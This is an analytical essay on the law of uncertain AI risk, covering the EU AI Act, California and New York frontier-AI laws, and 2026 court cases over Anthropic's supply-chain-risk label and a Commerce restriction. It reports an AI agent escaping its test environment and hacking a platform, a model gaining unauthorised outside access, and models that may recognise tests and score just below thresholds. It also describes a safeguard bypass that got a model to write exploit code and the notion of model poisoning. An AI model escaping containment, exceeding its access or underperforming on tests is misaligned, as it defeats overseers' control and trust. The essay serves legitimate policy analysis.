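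The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, although it had heard from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who has long warned about the technology. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business, a decision her lawyer attributed to First Amendment concerns. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) describes her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. Jurors do not give reasons, so they may have doubted the danger, or accepted it but thought chaining a door was not an appropriate response.

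California law makes the second explanation very plausible. In a case about activists who entered poultry farms, a state appeals court held in April 2026 that the necessity defense requires an emergency that threatens physical harm and leaves no legal alternative. As Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the activists' planning counted against them, because people with time to hire a veterinarian and train volunteers are not responding to a sudden emergency. The activists had also not used a legal procedure for reporting animal cruelty.

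Stop AI's protest has the same weaknesses. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that Kaufmyn believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and that the protest took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. A danger that may be years away leaves time for lawful protest, and locking an empty office does not prevent extinction. Another protester, Guido Reichstadter, made a version of the last-chance argument, saying that nobody knows when it will be too late to stop the race to superintelligence. That explains why someone might act early, but not why locking the office was the only option left.

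The poultry ruling left future defendants one possible defence. It held that someone who sincerely but wrongly believes that necessity makes a trespass legal may lack the intent required for certain offences, such as trespass with intent to interfere with a business. The jury would then examine what the protester believed about the law, without having to decide whether AI is dangerous.

A judge may keep evidence of catastrophic risk from the jury even in a civil case about AI. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred expert testimony on human extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Musk's lawyer objected that this would prevent the jury from understanding scientifically accepted risks, but the judge allowed the expert to discuss only the risks she had found credible.

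### What these defeats mean for governments

These cases do not show that the law forbids action against uncertain catastrophes. Wagner lost because he lacked standing and had sued a government that did not run the collider. A legislature does not need standing to pass a law, and a regulator acting under a valid statute does not have to show that it will be injured. Even under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state attorney general can sue without having lost money.

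Deference can protect an agency's decision to stop a technology as well as its decision to proceed. The judges who let Cassini fly deferred to NASA's assessment of the risk. A court would probably also have deferred if NASA had found the same risk too high and cancelled the mission.

German politicians eventually stopped the Kalkar reactor, as the farmer had asked the courts to do. Builders finished it in the mid-1980s, but the state government withheld permission to operate it, and the project ended in 1991 before the reactor ever ran. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, the German parliament sped up the closure of the country's other nuclear plants, and their owners sued. The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the law in 2016. It held that parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to act even without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous, but that the state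 had to compensate the owners for some of their losses.

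## What thresholds do AI laws set for themselves?

A legislature can write into a statute what an authority must prove before it acts, as in the three-ton bridge rule. The authority then doesn't also have to prove that a threat exists under a general legal doctrine. The EU, California and New York have passed such laws for frontier AI. All three laws impose duties on developers even when nobody has shown that their models are dangerous, but only the EU's law lets an authority take a model off the market.

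The EU amended its AI Act in summer 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the amendments postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The consolidated text published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, shows no changes to the articles on classifying, evaluating or restricting the most capable models. The Commission has had the power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

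### What the EU means by systemic risk

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Hand's formula also uses these two terms, but the Act sets no minimum for either and does not specify how to combine them.

A *systemic risk* is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because these effects only have to be foreseeable, the Commission has more room to act on future dangers than France would have under the public-security test. The category is also much wider than catastrophic risk. The examples in the Act's Recital 110 range from major accidents to the spread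 of false or discriminatory content.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, a model that can help a novice make a virus could eventually drop out of the category as better models appear, even though it would be just as dangerous.

### Counting operations

Officials cannot easily measure whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so the Act adds a number. Under Article 51, they presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Engineers estimate this figure, the *training compute*, with a rule of thumb:

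operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line.

Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross them. They also spare small developers, who cannot afford that much computing. But compute is only a proxy for ability, which is itself only a proxy for danger. Compute becomes a worse proxy for ability as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

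Under the EU law, the Commission must update the threshold when technology makes it out of date, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model does not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The presumption of systemic risk therefore moves the burden of proof to the developer, much as EU law does for pesticide makers.

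Developers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the Commission does not suspect a problem with a particular model.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission needs further grounds to act against a particular model.

| Step | Condition in the law |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance |
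| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the aim is to investigate systemic risks |
| Require measures to reduce the risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |

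The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts. Under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, an alert needs at least a simple majority. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but the experts must suspect something fairly specific, so a general worry about where AI is heading would not be enough. Article 90 also requires them to describe the facts and their reasons.

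The Commission can evaluate a model without an alert. Article 92 requires its AI Office, which enforces these rules, to consult a board of national representatives first, but requires no evidence against the model beyond its classification as a systemic-risk model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have for these evaluations. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

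The conditions are stricter when the Commission wants to require changes to the model or its safeguards. It must have a "serious and substantiated concern" that arises from an evaluation under Article 92. No court has yet interpreted that phrase, but "substantiated" presumably excludes conjecture, as the antibiotics ruling did, and "concern" suggests that the Commission need not prove the risk. For Heron, the hypothetical model that helped novices plan how to grow a virus, the developer's own experiment would justify an evaluation, but the Commission would have to carry one out before it could demand better safeguards.

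This pattern does not hold for the last step, a recall, because the Act sets no separate evidence test for it. Read literally, the Act would let the Commission withdraw a model on weaker evidence than it needs to demand a better filter. This may be because withdrawal is also a remedy for ordinary breaches, such as refusing to hand over documents. Judges are unlikely to accept the literal reading when the Commission withdraws a model because it is dangerous. The Commission would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough, and it could hardly do that without an evaluation.

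The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The implementing regulation adds a faster route by letting the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it starts proceedings for a fine. The Commission may do this if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage and there appears to be an infringement of the Act. This comes closest to an imminence test, but it also requires an apparent breach, so it would not cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

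### The first four months of enforcement

According to the European Commission, the AI Office treats informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers when talks are not enough. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when those powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

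Two incidents soon became the main subject. Over the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say how often models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming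 harder to monitor.

These are all uses of the lowest power. By late November the Commission had announced no evaluation, mitigation demand or recall.

The Commission may not be able to go much further over the incidents themselves. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this excludes testing from the Act. The Commission can answer that, under Recital 110, systemic risks may arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model", but a recital cannot override an article. The Commission's position is stronger if the escaped agent ran on a model the company already sold, because the duty to assess and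 reduce risks would then apply to that model.

The exemption matters most for loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory. The Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but it has no clear power to stop a company from training one or using it internally, especially outside the EU.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as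 murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute's numbers specify how severe the harm must be, but not how probable. If an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, the harm would be 20,000 times the minimum, but the statute does not indicate whether that chance is "material".

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the European Commission, California's officials cannot designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, so a developer that built a frontier model with less compute would not be covered until legislators changed the law.

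SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally. The law therefore covers internal use, where the EU's powers are in doubt. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens that deadline to 24 hours.

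The company itself sets the most important threshold, in its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework. The company may loosen the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments, which legislators adopted in early 2026. The final version drops the prohibition and largely follows SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its compute threshold. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in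 the Department of Financial Services oversees them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither state law gives an official the power to stop a model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have granted that power. California's attorney general might try to use the state's Unfair Competition Law to stop a release that violated SB 53. No court has decided whether that would work, and any order would probably last only until the developer published the required report.

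### What judges would still check

A statutory trigger replaces the general threat test, but judges can still review the decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the Act's statement that the CJEU can review every Commission decision made under the Act. The court can change a fine to any amount it considers right, but it can only annul or uphold a recall.

A developer might first challenge the legal basis for the interim measures, which the AI Act does not mention. The Commission relied on two articles that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines, but a power to keep a product off the market seems to go beyond such details. The CJEU held in 1980 that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation did not mention them, because a final decision might otherwise come too late. But EU legislators have since written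 such powers expressly into their laws on competition and online platforms, which suggests that they may have left them out of the AI Act deliberately.

The measure must also be proportionate, and the Commission must treat comparable developers alike. If two companies' models had escaped in similar ways and the Commission restricted only one, it would need an objective reason, such as weaker containment at that company. A legal challenge to the compute threshold itself would be harder to win. In 2008 the CJEU allowed the EU's emissions trading scheme to cover steelmakers before the competing aluminium and chemical industries, because a new and complex scheme could start in stages.

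The Commission must give reasons and normally hear the developer first. Judges would probably hold its experts to the standard of the titanium dioxide ruling, but would be much less likely to decide for themselves whether the concern was "serious".

In the United States, a company could argue that the state laws unconstitutionally force it to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California rule requiring online businesses to report whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because the rule made them give opinions on a contested subject. A court could view an assessment of catastrophic risk the same way. California would reply that it is asking for facts about a product, which states have more freedom to require. That argument is stronger for a report that a model escaped than for a prediction that a future model might escape.

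The objection that one state is regulating the whole country has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from closely confined pigs, almost all of which are raised in other states. Congress could override both AI laws by passing a federal one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but neither that order nor the June 2026 order on government access to new models repeals a state law.

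### Too vague or too demanding?

Critics can argue that phrases like "serious and substantiated concern" are too vague to test. Two competent officials could disagree about whether Heron's results raised a serious concern, and a judge would have no number to check either of them against. France lost the Scientology case over a similarly vague word.

The French law is only partly comparable, because it left investors unsure whether they needed permission at all, while an AI developer can calculate whether the main duties apply to it. The vague phrase applies after officials have evaluated a particular model and can be made to explain their decision. It is still a problem for a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards, because the company cannot know in advance what result would trigger a demand.

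The opposite complaint is that the triggers are too hard to meet for a technology that changes within months. More than three months after the AI Office gained its powers, it was still asking for information about the summer's incidents. An evaluation would take longer, and by the end the developer might have replaced the model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support every step up to removal from the market. They also objected that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

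The wording of the Act explains only part of the delay. The Commission does not have to finish asking questions before it investigates a systemic risk, and it could have begun an evaluation in August. Its preference for dialogue and its small staff probably matter as much, and a lower evidentiary threshold would not change either. The wording is a bigger obstacle when the danger comes from a model that has not yet been released.

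The Commission could reduce both problems by publishing in advance the test results that it would normally treat as a serious and substantiated concern, such as novices using a model with its safeguards on succeeding twice as often as novices working without the model. Developers would know which results could lead to action, and officials could act as soon as they had such a result. But publishing the threshold would also give developers a reason to train models to score just below it, and a model that recognises the test may do so even if nobody trained it to. Officials would then be relying on a wrong measurement, as Pittsburgh was when it kept the Fern Hollow Bridge open.

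## How did US courts judge the security case against Anthropic in 2026?

In 2026 two US courts decided whether the government had met the statutory threshold for labelling Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. The term means roughly the risk that someone may sabotage or manipulate technology the government uses. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

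The government alleged that Claude might fail the military when soldiers needed it, and neither court had to consider whether it could cause a mass catastrophe. But the government relied on the facts that nobody can fully inspect an AI model and that its next version may behave differently, which also worry people who fear such a catastrophe.

### From a contract clause to a security label

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

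That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security.

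Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that these were separate designations, which it challenged in separate courts.

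### Two definitions of the same risk

Congress enacted the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after concluding in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes the 2018 act as rarely used.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
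|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
| Milder measures | The Secretary must determine that they are not reasonably available | The same |
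| Notice to the supplier beforehand | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Both definitions cover what someone "may" do, so neither statute requires the government to prove that sabotage is likely. The courts disagreed about how much evidence the government needs to show that sabotage is possible.

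### Two early orders

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the Ninth Circuit later paused the appeal at both sides' request.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer financial losses it could not recover, but gave more weight to the military's interest in choosing its own AI supplier during an "active military conflict". The judges expressly left the merits undecided and asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

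### The four-page memo

Lin found the government's entire rationale in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic submitted detailed evidence that once the department or its contractor installs a model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for use.

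The government offered no evidence to the contrary and changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that access to installed models was not the department's "true concern". They now cited the risk of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would hide a fault in a future version.

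Lin also found no support for the fear of sabotage. The government had not shown that its tests would miss a planted fault. It had begun an audit of the Anthropic software it already used, but did not claim to have found any tampering. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was distrust, largely because of the company's public criticism. Lin held that, even with "maximum deference", the government had no articulable basis to suspect covert sabotage. She read § 3252 as covering hidden attacks, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

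Lin also held that concerns about future models were not urgent, because the department decides when to install them. The department therefore had no good reason to act before hearing from Anthropic, which could have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of the technology. She cited an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit that required the government to notify a company before labelling it a Chinese military company, unless there was a particular need for urgency.

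Hegseth had declared that no milder measures were reasonably available, but Lin found no sign that he had considered any. The statute also required him to discuss such measures in his notices to Congress, but he did not. One milder measure was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not raised this problem and that existing rules on subcontractors appeared to address it.

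### Was the security reason the real one?

Deferring to officials' expertise makes little sense if their stated reason is a *pretext*, a cover for the real one, and Lin thought the government's reason was. Michael's memo was dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth announced the result, and Hegseth signed the designation a day later. The government's record showed no documented supply chain concern about Anthropic from the years before the dispute.

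Officials did other things that were hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had been willing to force Anthropic to keep supplying the military. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

The government's lawyers further weakened the security case by describing how little the § 3252 designation covered. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Code from a sabotaged model could endanger such a system. They added that the department could forbid this use separately, but it is odd that a measure against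 sabotage did not already forbid it.

The email about the contract is more ambiguous than Lin allowed. If the danger came from Anthropic's restrictions, removing them would reduce it, so officials could sincerely call the company a risk one day and negotiate with it the next. But the email still damages the government's case under § 3252, because that statute concerns dangers like a hostile supplier secretly planting a fault, which a new contract would not prevent.

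Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She held that the company was entitled to a permanent injunction, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

### "Ample support" under the broader law

The D.C. Circuit held that the Department of War had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave three main reasons. First, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. Second, those restrictions had already blocked requests from government users more than once. Third, a recent dispute over an operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as the department intended.

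All three reasons rely partly on past events, which makes them stronger than a bare fear of sabotage, but the facts Lin described make the last two look less serious. The government repeatedly relied in her court on an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users. Some prompts failed, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

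The courts also emphasised different restrictions. Lin noted that the ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was only a contract term, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas focused on the principles that Anthropic trains into the model. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a model's training may lead it to refuse a task that no contract forbids.

The majority read § 4713 as not requiring the department to show hostile intent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can be "manipulating" its design to deny a function, even if its intentions are good.

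This reading also weakened Anthropic's best factual argument, that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The department could refuse an update, as Lin had pointed out, but its soldiers would then be using an increasingly outdated model.

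The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the need to move quickly allowed the department to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it. It also held that any violation of the statute's notice rule was harmless, because the department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March and Hegseth had considered and rejected the company's response in June. This second holding is not very convincing, because Hegseth had publicly declared in February that his decision was final. His refusal to change it in June is therefore weak evidence that an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

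### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought § 4713 did not authorise the exclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" in light of the words listed with it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress had not meant the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

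The majority has a good reply based on the statutory text, since the 2010 statute covers only an "adversary" and Congress chose "any person" eight years later. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even without intending sabotage.

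That argument describes a real problem for a military buyer, but it applies to many suppliers. On the majority's reading, a company that programs its software to stop when a licence expires may also be manipulating a product to deny its function. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. "Any person" specifies who can create the risk but not what they must do to create it, and Henderson's reading gives more effect to the word "maliciously". Her interpretation therefore seems to fit the list as a whole better, although the majority's is a plausible reading of "manipulate" by itself.

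### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

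Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning and argues that Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The § 4713 designation remains in effect until the full court acts.

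### How much does the wording explain?

The D.C. Circuit treated the two rulings as compatible. Bot Mutiny reports that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition but held that they did not control a case under the broader one.

The difference in statutory wording explains the D.C. Circuit's result much better than it explains Lin's. If the D.C. Circuit had applied § 3252, it would probably have ruled for Anthropic, because the majority did not find that the company was an adversary or would secretly subvert a system. Lin might have accepted under § 4713 that Anthropic's training "manipulates" Claude, but she would still have had several reasons to rule against the government, including its failure to consider milder measures and its retaliation against the company's speech.

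The two statutes have almost the same rule on milder measures, but the courts applied it very differently. Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had compared the alternatives and found only a standard phrase. The D.C. Circuit allowed him to make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining how each contractor used Claude. Lin required an official to show that he had considered a milder measure, while the D.C. Circuit was more deferential and accepted a sensible reason for not pursuing one.

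The statutes also can't explain the courts' disagreement about free speech, since both applied the same First Amendment. Lin emphasised Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's complaint that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Katsas relied on the timeline. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the part of his opinion where he pointed out that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still awarded it a contract. Officials acted only after the company refused the "all lawful uses" clause.

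The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which a dispute over contract terms could plausibly explain. Lin also reviewed a ban across the whole federal government and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. The government conceded that no statute authorised that order. Measures so much broader than the military's needs look more like punishment. But Lin found that the § 3252 designation was retaliatory too, so the courts also disagreed about the government's motive.

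The two courts also drew different conclusions from the government's description of the risk. In Lin's court, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. Lin inferred that accepting the clause would not have prevented the designation, so the company's refusal could not fully explain it. The D.C. Circuit treated the refusal itself as the reason for the exclusion. Its account makes sense if the government feared that Claude would openly refuse requests, but Lin's is more convincing if the government feared hidden sabotage.

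### What opacity can prove

At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both are reasonable concerns about any large AI model, not just Anthropic's. A little arithmetic shows how much opacity adds to a fear of sabotage:

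*P*(undetected fault) = *P*(supplier plants a fault) × *P*(tests miss it).

Suppose a supplier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of planting a fault, and tests would miss half of such faults. The chance of an undetected fault is then 1 in 2,000. If the model were so opaque that tests never worked, that chance would only double, to 1 in 1,000. Opacity makes a suspicion of sabotage more serious, but the government still needs a reason to suspect the supplier. Lin found that it had none. The D.C. Circuit did not need to find one because it read § 4713 to cover restrictions that a supplier imposes openly.

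If the feared fault could arise without anyone planting it, as in a loss of control, an official would instead have to estimate how often training produces dangerous behaviour, and the supplier's honesty would matter much less. The model's opacity would be a good reason to doubt reassuring test results. But if all frontier models are similarly opaque, that supports testing or restricting all of them, not just the one whose developer has been in a dispute with the government.

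Lin's point about future models would also help a developer less in a dispute over public safety. The department could wait for evidence because it could decline to install a new version of Claude, but a regulator usually cannot control when a company releases a model to the public. On the other hand, a buyer that stops using a product does not prevent anyone else from using it, so judges who let the military drop a supplier it distrusts may still demand much more evidence for a ban on sales to the public.

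The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also complicate efforts to make AI safer. Katsas noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. The majority's definition covers safeguards like this one, which deny a function through the model's design. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary for national security, and a military buyer is unlikely to object to this particular safeguard. But the definition covers safeguards that regulators want as well as those the military dislikes, so one agency could require a developer to include a feature that another agency treats as a risk.

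## Can a government restrict AI on evidence it does not disclose?

In the supply-chain cases, judges could read the government's memo and decide whether it supported the label. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a private letter that did not explain why. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

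On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it withdrew both models worldwide.

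### A disputed bypass

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found the method. It got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

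*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, and officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws were minor and already known. It also said that no developer can make a model immune to bypasses of this kind, so recalling a model over this one would set a standard that would halt almost all new releases.

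Anthropic then tested the claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including some from other companies, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

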